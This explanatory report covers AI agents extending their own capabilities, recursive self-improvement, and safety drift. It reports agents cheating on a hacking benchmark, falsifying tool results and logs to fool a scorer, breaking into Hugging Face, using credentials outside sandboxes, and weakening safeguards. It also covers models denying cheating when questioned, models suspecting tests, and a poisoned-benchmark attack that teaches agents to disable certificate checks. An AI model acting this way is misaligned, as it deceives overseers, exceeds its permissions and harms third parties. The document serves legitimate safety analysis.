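The agents wrongly concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automatic scorer would fail any agent that had clearly cheated. They called agents that had already seen a flag obtained by cheating "poisoned". So instead of just submitting the flags, they tried over several days to learn how the scorer worked and to make their cheating look legitimate, including by tampering with logs and transcripts. More than 7% of the transcripts in the investigators' dataset contained tool results that an agent had deliberately falsified, though all the falsified results the investigators saw were easily spotted tests of the technique.

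The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. One agent found credentials for the site and later a way to get files from its servers. Within hours, hundreds of others were using the same method to collect data and try to gain deeper access. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

Of the six kinds of extension, the agents mostly acquired tools and memory. An agent on the board could use methods that hundreds of others had tested, and the board outlasted any single run. PHASEONE10841 handed its work to a second agent, which had the same task and a larger budget and later organised much of the research into cheating. The agents' weights did not change, but with a shared memory they could do far more as a group than they could have done alone.

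The investigators looked for motives in the agents' written reasoning. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted the solution to a particular task, and some wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. In one of the worst exceptions, an agent proposed a malicious code change under a misleading description.

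This evidence has gaps. Greenblatt notes that almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. An unreleased internal model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. OpenAI had withdrawn the internal model, so the investigators couldn't run it again under different conditions, as Irregular did with its agents. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the hack. They don't think it misled them, but they can't be sure.

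### How often agents cross a line

Repeated tests give some idea of how often agents act as they have in the worst incidents. Anthropic has tested its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. The results are in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has counted how often models attempt to cheat on its cybersecurity tests.

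| Test | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox | Claude Mythos 5 | 39% of scenarios |
| Used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% of scenarios |
| Used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% of scenarios |
| Attempted to cheat on a cybersecurity test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% of runs |
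| Attempted to cheat on a cybersecurity test | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% of runs |

The two sets of figures aren't comparable. The institute defines cheating as an action that serves the task's goal but is either out of scope or explicitly prohibited, so its rates don't separate the two. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. When questioned afterwards, the models often failed to admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

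Anthropic's figures are more encouraging, because the rate for the Mythos line fell by more than nine tenths between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. But a low rate for one agent is less reassuring when thousands run at once and can communicate. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a forbidden message board, and their choices were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

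1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

The agents that joined the board at OpenAI didn't have to be the kind that would have set one up.

A bigger difficulty is that models often suspect they are in a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

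To see how much this could matter, let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of misconduct in those runs, and r₀ its rate in the others. The measured rate is then

m = a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₀.

Suppose the measured misconduct rate, m, is 3.1%, and the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, a, is 96%. If suspicion makes no difference, the misconduct rate in runs without suspicion, r₀, is also 3.1%. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, all the misconduct comes from the remaining 4% of runs, and r₀ is 0.031/0.04, or about 78%. These figures are not estimates of r₀, because the two percentages come from different tests and a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it or act on it. But the measured rate alone is consistent with almost any value between 3.1% and 78%.

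Suspicion appeared less often in Opus 5.5's outputs than in Mythos 5.2's, but the two models had almost the same rate. This is a weak reason to doubt the worst case, because it suggests that suspicion is probably not the only thing keeping the rate low.

Suspicion of being tested can also raise the rate, so the bias could be in either direction. A model that thinks stray credentials are part of a puzzle may use them more readily than it would on a customer's machine. At OpenAI, the agents investigated the scorer because they knew that something would score them.

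### A drive for capability, or a way to finish the task

Some observers think the Hugging Face incident confirms an old prediction. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) calls it even more "exactly what has been predicted" than its author had thought possible. There is a good case for this view, because the theory of instrumental goals implies that an agent with almost any aim will find resources useful. The agents in this incident gathered credentials, data and one another's help in pursuit of a benchmark score.

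A more modest explanation is that the agents acted only to finish the task, and the trouble arose because people had stated the limits badly or not at all.

Most of the evidence about motives favours the modest explanation. The message board began with an agent that thought its task was impossible, and many of the tasks may really have been. The investigators estimated that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs couldn't be exploited through the intended weakness, and as far as they could tell, all or nearly all of the agents in the attack had started with ExploitGym tasks. The model that raided the wallet had run out of funds, and the AI Scientist had run out of time. Rule-breaking in PostTrainBench also tended to follow repeated failures.

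Irregular's experiment is better evidence than any of these incidents because the researchers varied whether the application had an easy fix. The agent was less likely to retrain its model when an easy fix was available, as one would expect if it mainly wanted to resolve the complaint. An agent that valued capability for its own sake would have had much the same reason to retrain the model in either case.

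The agents' persistence after they had found the answers can be explained without a drive. They believed that the answers alone would get them disqualified, so to them the task wasn't finished. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, told Sabin that even she was surprised by how obsessively they thought about the scorer. She compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so that they can swap it.

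ROME's mining fits the modest explanation worst, because no task called for it. The agents that joined the Hugging Face attack to get shared infrastructure or credentials are a less clear case. They were acquiring things for general use, as a drive for capability would predict, but they may have planned to use them for more cheating on the same benchmark.

Neither a drive to extend oneself nor a wish to finish one's own task explains one part of the story well. Agents on the board recruited others to end their own runs deliberately so that the group could learn how the scorer responded. An agent that ends its run gains no capability and gives up its own chance at the task. Perhaps these agents had little to lose, since a "poisoned" agent thought it had already failed, but something still led them to act for the benefit of the group.

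The claim that the limits were badly stated is also weaker than the claim about motives. Agents in ExploitGym are told to hack, which makes the boundary less obvious than in an office job. But nobody needs a written rule to see that a benchmark doesn't license breaking into another company, and at least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max correctly restated the rule about OpenAI's models hours before breaking it. Clearer instructions would probably prevent some of this behaviour, though not all of it.

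Training may have taught some of this behavior directly. Agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May, and if those that did so scored better, training would have reinforced the habit. Such an agent might then look for a board even for an easy task. METR wants AI companies to investigate questions of this kind. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major companies, and it argues that the central questions are what motives lay behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives.

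Current evidence suggests that agents sometimes extend their capabilities without being asked, and even against instructions, when a task is blocked. There is little evidence that they acquire capabilities for no particular purpose. This distinction matters less as tasks get longer, because an agent responsible for a company's servers for a year might find a use for nearly any credential in doing its assigned job.

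## Whether self-made gains compound

An agent that repairs its own editing tool can use the repaired tool to make its next repair. If every improvement made the next one larger, a series of small changes could add up to an enormous one. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

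A machine that can improve itself produces this result only if its improvements stay large enough from one round to the next.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose an agent's first round of self-improvement makes it 10% better, and each later round gains r times as much as the round before. After n rounds, the total gain in percent is

10 + 10r + 10r² + … + 10rⁿ⁻¹.

If r is below 1, this total never exceeds 10/(1 − r)%. With r = 0.5, the rounds gain 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the total approaches 20%. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. With r = 1.1, the agent is 159% better after 10 rounds and about 980% better after 25. The formula adds the percentages for simplicity. Multiplying them would be more accurate, but with r = 0.5 that only raises the total from 20% to about 21%.

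An agent can improve a great deal without explosive growth. With r = 0.9, the gains shrink toward zero but still add up to 100%.

The formula also leaves out how long each round takes. If r is 1.1 but each round takes twice as long as the last, progress still slows over time. In practice, r is also unlikely to stay constant. It may be high while an agent repairs a faulty scaffold, then fall once few faults remain.

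A single installed tool has an r close to zero. If Whisper makes an agent 10% more useful overall, the total stays at about 10%, because transcripts don't help the agent find its next program. Installing 50 such programs would bring 50 separate gains, but the earlier gains wouldn't make the later ones any larger. A tool raises r only if it helps the agent make further improvements, as a training library or a good set of test tasks might.

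### Experiments that test the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, but the procedure for choosing what to work on is fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent carries out tasks, and the meta agent reads past results and can rewrite any part of the program, including itself.

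The researchers ran the system on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether conferences had accepted or rejected AI research papers. The other was to write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. After 100 rounds, the median score over five runs had risen from 0.0 to 0.710 on the papers and from 0.060 to 0.372 on the robot. When the researchers kept the original meta agent throughout, the paper score was still 0.0 and the robot score reached only 0.213.

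Some of the changes were general aids to research. One version added a program that recorded every version's scores and calculated whether they were rising. Another kept notes on what had gone wrong. It noted that one correction had gone too far, since the new version accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy had dropped from 61% to 52%. It planned stricter grounds for rejection.

These habits could be useful for other tasks, so Zhang and colleagues moved the evolved programs to a new one, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They gave the system 50 rounds to produce a better grader and kept the meta agent fixed throughout, so the results would measure how good it already was at making improvements.

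| Meta agent | Task agent at the start | Median gain in test score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 |
| Original | Evolved on the earlier jobs | 0.100 |
| Evolved on the earlier jobs | Original | 0.620 |
| Evolved on the earlier jobs | Evolved on the earlier jobs | 0.630 |

This is close to the matched comparison that a test of recursion requires, and the evolved improver clearly does better, but the baseline was very weak. The original task agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and in most runs the original meta agent couldn't fix the format in 50 rounds. Much of the 0.620 may come from getting the format right.

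A longer experiment is less favourable to compounding. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 200 rounds on the grading job, this time letting it edit its meta agent. It reached 0.640 when it started from the evolved program and 0.610 when it started from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. The evolved improver seems to have provided a head start that mostly disappeared as the other runs caught up. The gain was also modest when the system started with a strong human-built grader, with accuracy on the full benchmark rising from 56.1% to 60.1%.

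Zhang and colleagues write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The underlying language model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed, and in the main experiments so did the rule for choosing which versions to develop. To estimate r, researchers would need to test a series of improvers, each from the same starting point. Comparing only two can show that the later one is better, but not whether the gains are growing or shrinking.

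AIDE², which the company Weco announced in July 2026, is a more practical system. It builds on AIDE, Weco's existing agent that does machine-learning research by writing and testing code. According to Noqta, a technology site, AIDE² adds an outer loop that rewrites AIDE's search strategy, instructions and safeguards, tests the new version on a varied set of tasks, and keeps it only if it beats the best so far. The outer loop runs on Claude Opus 4.7. The agents it modifies run on Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model that allows many more trials for the same money.

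AIDE² took 100 steps in eight days and found seven successively better versions, so more than nine in ten proposals failed to beat the best version so far. By Weco's account, the result also beat a scaffold that its own staff had tuned for two years. That is impressive for eight days of work, but it shows only that the product improved. For the gains to compound, an improved AIDE would have to take over the outer loop and find further improvements faster than its predecessor. Weco hasn't shown that it would do so over a long run.

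### The loop inside AI companies

AI companies run a much larger loop, in which current models help build the next ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether this loop is speeding up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

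Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give results between 1.1 and 2.9.

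The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that the earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

A company can also speed up by buying more computers or hiring more people, and neither would be evidence of compounding. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance, instead of twice.

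Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers speed up. METR reports no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redactions. He also says that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but the unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

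METR's estimate is also limited because it covers only well-specified tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in these fields, which makes them easier to train for. Progress hasn't accelerated on the fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, Epoch AI has only about a year of data on this measure from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a change.

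### How much research agents finish alone

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) approaches the question from the other end, by measuring what its agents contribute to the research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Research task | Estimated share finished without human help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
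| Would take a person four to eight hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to October |
| Writing the code that serves a model to users | 25%, August to October |

The change since March is large, but OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so it doesn't measure ability alone. The true improvement could be larger if researchers now assign harder tasks, or smaller if they have learned which tasks suit an agent.

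A 46% success rate is very useful to a researcher who can step in when the agent gets stuck, but much less useful in a loop without people. An agent that gets one independent attempt at each of five such tasks in a row would complete all five about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). Retries would help if the agent could recognise its failures.

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not grow as fast as the amount of code and the number of experiments. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. That same month, Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported the company's estimate that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. The amount of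 work done can therefore increase threefold or fourfold while progress increases much less.

Anthropic's figures on code raise the same problem. *When AI builds itself*, the company's June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He adds that others at METR disagree.

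An eightfold increase in code seems larger than faster coding alone would explain. If research needs a fixed amount of code per project, and coding used to take half of a researcher's time, then even instant coding would only double both their research and their code. Replies to Kwa raise this point. Researchers who produce eight times as much code must be using it differently, perhaps by testing many ideas that weren't worth the effort before. If good ideas turn up no more often among these extra tests, most of the new code adds little.

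### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from METR's estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. She works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted parts.

Cotra's calculation starts from the fact that models improve both because companies use more computing power and because they find better algorithms that get more out of it. Suppose each of these used to contribute one doubling of a model's effective computing power in some period, for two doublings in all. Doubling the pace means four doublings in the same period. If computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so progress on algorithms must be three times as fast. If algorithms contributed two thirds of the progress to begin with, it must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for some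 uncertainty and uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so making them faster doesn't speed up algorithms by the same factor. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which gives

speed of algorithmic progress = √(L · C),

where L is the amount of research labour and C the computing power available for experiments, both relative to the old level. If C stays the same, doubling the speed takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so the required labour keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is a factor of 10. It happens to be close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

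A factor of 10 here means that every researcher does everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading. This differs from having ten times as many employees, who would get in each other's way. Probably no one at Anthropic works this fast, so some part of the calculation may be wrong. The obvious candidate is the equal weighting of labour and experiments, since the result is very sensitive to it.

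The formula implies that AI is already helping researchers enormously, but that most of this help is lost before it reaches the models. Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress again would take another fourfold increase in labour, from 10 times the old level to 40 times, even if ideas got no harder to find. Gains compound only if better models speed up researchers enough to overcome this loss. Cotra thinks they could do so very quickly. She says a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

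### Scarce computing power and harder ideas

Thorstad is much more sceptical. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field develops, so steady progress requires more and more effort. The standard example is computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that speeding up one part of a process stops helping once another part becomes the bottleneck.

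Slow experiments are one such bottleneck. Suppose a new model takes six months to produce, half of it spent on research and half on a training run that faster thinking can't shorten. Making the research ten times faster reduces the total to 3.3 months, so progress is about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast research would only double the rate of progress. A company could escape this limit by learning more from small experiments or by updating its models between large training runs.

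Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, have replied to both arguments. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson accept that ideas get harder to find. They ask how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles, a number that plays roughly the same role as r. If it is above 1 and AI systems do the research, each advance adds more research capacity than the next one requires, so progress accelerates even as ideas get harder to find. Human researchers have never had this advantage, because a better chip doesn't create more chip designers. Eth and Davidson think a value above 1 is quite possible given the evidence.

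The usual reply about computing power is that a more efficient algorithm also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same data centre can run more of them. This helps only if small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. Some methods that work well in a small model fail in a large one, and a researcher who has to test at full size gains much less from the added efficiency.

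The economic data don't settle whether self-made gains compound. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) used figures from four AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. Its basic model implied that labour can replace computing power fairly well. A version that accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest AI models implied that the two are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

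In OpenAI's survey of its own researchers, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep its coding agents. Giving up that much computing power would be a very bad trade if it were an absolute limit on progress. This is weak evidence, though, because the question was hypothetical and people tend to be poor judges of what they could do without.

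Disagreement about AI's present abilities matters as much as disagreement about limits. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work. He measures tasks by how long they would take a person, and looks at the length that an AI system completes 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 and 9 minutes. He thinks benchmarks favour neat tasks with clear answers, and that real research is messier.

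Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to use benchmark results to predict when research will be automated. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because an agent that needs frequent help can still make a researcher much faster. He also has almost no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks that researchers hand over may be impossible.

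Forecasts for the next few years depend heavily on how much of AI research resembles work that a computer can check. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at the engineering needed to run large clusters of processors. Experiments would then be much easier and good ideas scarcer relative to good execution, but he doesn't think the resulting models would be dramatically different in nature. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reaches the opposite conclusion from AI's rapid progress in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics. He expects AI systems to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then to fit a great deal of progress into a single year.

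Recent events support Patel's view, since AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems sooner than most people expected. But a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of processors. Even if AI became as good at inventing training methods as it is at proving theorems, it could therefore still make slower progress on training methods.

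### A single agent acting alone

Even if the loop at Anthropic is compounding, its gains also depend on the data centres, training data and specialist staff that Anthropic supplies, and on its having a way to use each new model. An agent acting alone has to obtain these itself or do without.

Without it, the agent can still rewrite its scaffold and collect skills, but no current evidence that such gains compound while the weights stay the same is much stronger than the Hyperagents results. The agent might also keep improving by switching to better models as other people release them, but its own improvements wouldn't make the next release arrive sooner.

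An agent's gains could most plausibly compound if it trained its own successor, but this is also the most expensive route. On a small scale, SEAL's returns diminished after about two rounds. At full scale, the research would be costly even before any training. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time per day at list prices, and the top tenth used $23,000 or more.

An agent could try to earn money to pay for its own improvement. A better agent might earn more, buy more computing power and improve again, so its gains could compound without a company funding it. But it would be competing for customers against the latest models from companies that spend far more on improving them. Unless it found work that those models couldn't do as cheaply, its income would probably fall as they improved.

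An agent that works inside an AI company is already close to the weights and processors. But a training run large enough to produce a better frontier model would be hard to hide, because it would take processors away from other projects. An agent trying to influence its successors could more easily alter the company's own process for developing models, by changing the training data, tests or monitoring while doing its assigned work. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disclosed a case in October in which two of its internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI systems.

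## Safety when an agent changes after it was tested

A safety test covers one combination of weights, scaffold and tools. If an agent makes a lasting change to any of these, the result is an untested combination, even if the change is small and leads to no further improvement.

The test can then be wrong in two ways. First, it may underestimate the agent's abilities. For example, an agent might fail to break into a practice server because the testers' sandbox lacked a common security program, but be able to install that program within a minute on a customer's machine. Developers sometimes overlook much simpler enhancements. In a public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 evaluations left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. It considered a serious underestimate unlikely and said it had started to track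 such gaps.

The test results may also describe behaviour the agent no longer shows. An agent that refused every harmful request in testing may accept some of them once its memory is full of notes from other work. This is harder to notice than a new ability, because nothing looks wrong until someone makes a harmful request.

Developers can't test every possible version of an agent in advance. If an agent may or may not have saved each of 20 skills, there are 2²⁰ possible skill libraries, or more than a million.

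### How safe behaviour drifts

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they change their weights, memory, tools or control logic. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through the software problems in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and drew lessons from its attempts. With those lessons in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before the exercise.

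The share of requests that it carried out rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. The content of the lessons may not be the cause, since any long technical text might make a model more likely to treat a request as routine programming. A comparison with unrelated notes of the same length would help settle this.

| What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After | After a simple fix |
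|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Control logic | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of well-rated actions | Cases where the agent acted against the user or its employer | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

An automatic search for better ways to solve programming exercises made a seemingly innocuous change to the agent's control logic, having it produce three answers and combine them. The combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request can also be the most dangerous.

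For the third experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past actions and the ratings they received, then gave seven models a new case to handle. Some models that had read about highly rated refunds offered refunds nobody had requested. The experiment shows that models will follow a misleading record, but because the researchers wrote the histories, it doesn't show that ordinary work produces one. A simulation of 100 customer conversations addresses this gap. The agent behaved steadily until about the 60th conversation, then became much less safe shortly after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

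Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. Two small models trained for 200 steps on programming problems they had written themselves, and their safety declined throughout, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. Regular testing should catch a decline this slow, but an agent that changes after a single conversation could misbehave for weeks before its next test.

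The fixes in the table were short instructions, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules. They all helped, but none restored the original behaviour. The models are more than a year old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones.

A newer study suggests ordinary work is less dangerous than these results imply. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of an agent and a skill-learning method, all running on MiniMax-M2.7. They erased the conversation and files after every task, so that only saved skills could influence the next one. Each sequence of tasks alternated harmful requests with related ordinary ones and ended with three ordinary tasks in a new session.

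In one example, a user asks for a script that sends a computer's private settings to an outside address whenever programmers save their work. The agent writes the script and saves it as a skill for the team's standard setup. Many tasks later, somebody asks for the standard setup on a new machine, and the agent installs the script along with everything else. Without the saved skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

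All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 loaded them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. Harm occurred in 13.1% of the final tasks on average, but in only 1.5% when Mao and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with ordinary ones, so most of the danger came from people's earlier requests to the agent. In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, the rate more than doubled after three harmful tasks, from 16.0% to 35.3%, and reached 41.3% after nine.

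Watching an agent's behaviour can miss an unsafe skill. One learning method gave OpenClaw unsafe skills that applied to a wide range of tasks, but the agent never loaded them in the final session and did no harm, so it would have passed a test of its behaviour. Better performance also doesn't mean that a change was safe. Of the 15 harmful combinations, 12 completed more ordinary tasks in the new session than the same agent did without learning.

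Written guidance can have lasting effects too. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 short statements of values and had it improve a program over 15 sessions, though they didn't measure safety. Statements that favoured openness to change produced longer and more complex programs than those that favoured caution. On one programming-contest problem, the two groups of programs used entirely different search methods. Each session builds on the code from the one before, so deleting the statement later wouldn't undo the choices it had encouraged.

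When the agent could also revise its own values, the range of average scores across the statements shrank to about a third. The statements grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task. A safety principle in the same file might get lost among such advice, or the agent might rewrite it. Liang and colleagues avoided this by keeping the safety rules fixed even when the agent could edit its values.

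### Harm that arrives with the software

The drift in these studies came from agents' own records and changes. Software from elsewhere can be harmful from the start.

Language models sometimes invent the name of a software package. This is usually harmless, because no such package exists and the installation fails. But public registries generally let people publish under unused names, so an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register one and put malicious code there. The installation then succeeds, and the agent gets no error message to reveal its mistake. The agent may install the package seconds after making up the name, without first looking at it as a programmer might.

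Malicious skills in public registries are harder to screen for than ordinary malware because part of a skill is instructions in ordinary language, which a virus scanner may not be able to judge. An agent that follows those instructions acts with all the permissions its user has granted. Digital signatures would help against tampering. They identify the publisher and show that nobody has altered the skill since it was signed, but a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious skill.

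The agent may not spot the problem itself. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by adding malicious code to eight popular open-source projects, then asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the samples, and GPT-4o refused 0.27%. Explicitly telling the models to check for safety raised the best model's refusal rate to 69.0%, so most of the failures came from not checking. Because all the samples were malicious, the test didn't measure how many safe projects the more careful agent would reject.

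A self-modifying agent can pick up a flaw from the benchmark it uses to improve. Compilers are programs that translate source code into a form computers can run. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described one that secretly added a flaw to other programs. It also added this behavior to any new compiler it produced, so rebuilding the compiler from clean source code didn't help. Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether something similar could happen to agents that rewrite themselves in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*.

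Their benchmark contained programming tasks that an agent could pass only by switching off a routine check that a website is genuine. This requirement seemed plausible because the benchmark's test websites had no trusted certificates. The agents learned too general a lesson and wrote it into their own instructions or tools. They then switched off the check in programs for ordinary websites, where it would have worked. The attacker never had access to the agent or its model.

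Each agent in the table wrote 30 programs for ordinary tasks, and the figures count the programs with the check switched off.

| System and model | After a clean benchmark | After the poisoned benchmark | After further work on a clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with an altered prompt, Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 30 | 28 |

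Roesner and Kohno had to change the Darwin Gödel Machine's standard prompt, a request for general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks, before their attack worked. The system's designers had written the prompt to discourage narrow fixes and reward hacking, so its protection against the attack was probably accidental. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote no unsafe programs in the altered Darwin Gödel Machine but wrote them every time in the other two systems, so a test in the first would have been a poor guide to its behaviour in the others.

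The flaw was hard to remove for anyone who didn't already know about it. In every system, at least 27 of the 30 programs were still unsafe after further training against a general security benchmark. Training against a benchmark designed for this flaw reduced the number of unsafe programs to 8 in the Darwin Gödel Machine and to 0 in the other two systems, though only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction.

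Review by other models didn't reliably help either. The Self-Improving Coding Agent has a committee of three model reviewers, which approved the flawed instructions. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer that could veto changes over security problems. It approved the first change on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, but required a safe version in the next round.

These experiments show that the attack is possible, but they provide little evidence of how likely it is. They involved only a few runs, and every task in the main benchmark pushed towards the same flaw. A real attacker would probably have to hide a few bad tasks among hundreds of good ones, and the effect might be too weak to matter.

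### What company thresholds cover

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability. Some of these levels concern self-improvement, but they depend mostly on how much a model contributes to AI research.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, includes self-improvement among its tracked risks. A model reaches the High level if it helps each OpenAI researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant would. OpenAI then can't release the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, which includes fully automated AI research, the company also needs sufficient safeguards during development.

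OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places long-range autonomy and autonomous replication in a separate group of research categories, which don't have the same thresholds. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

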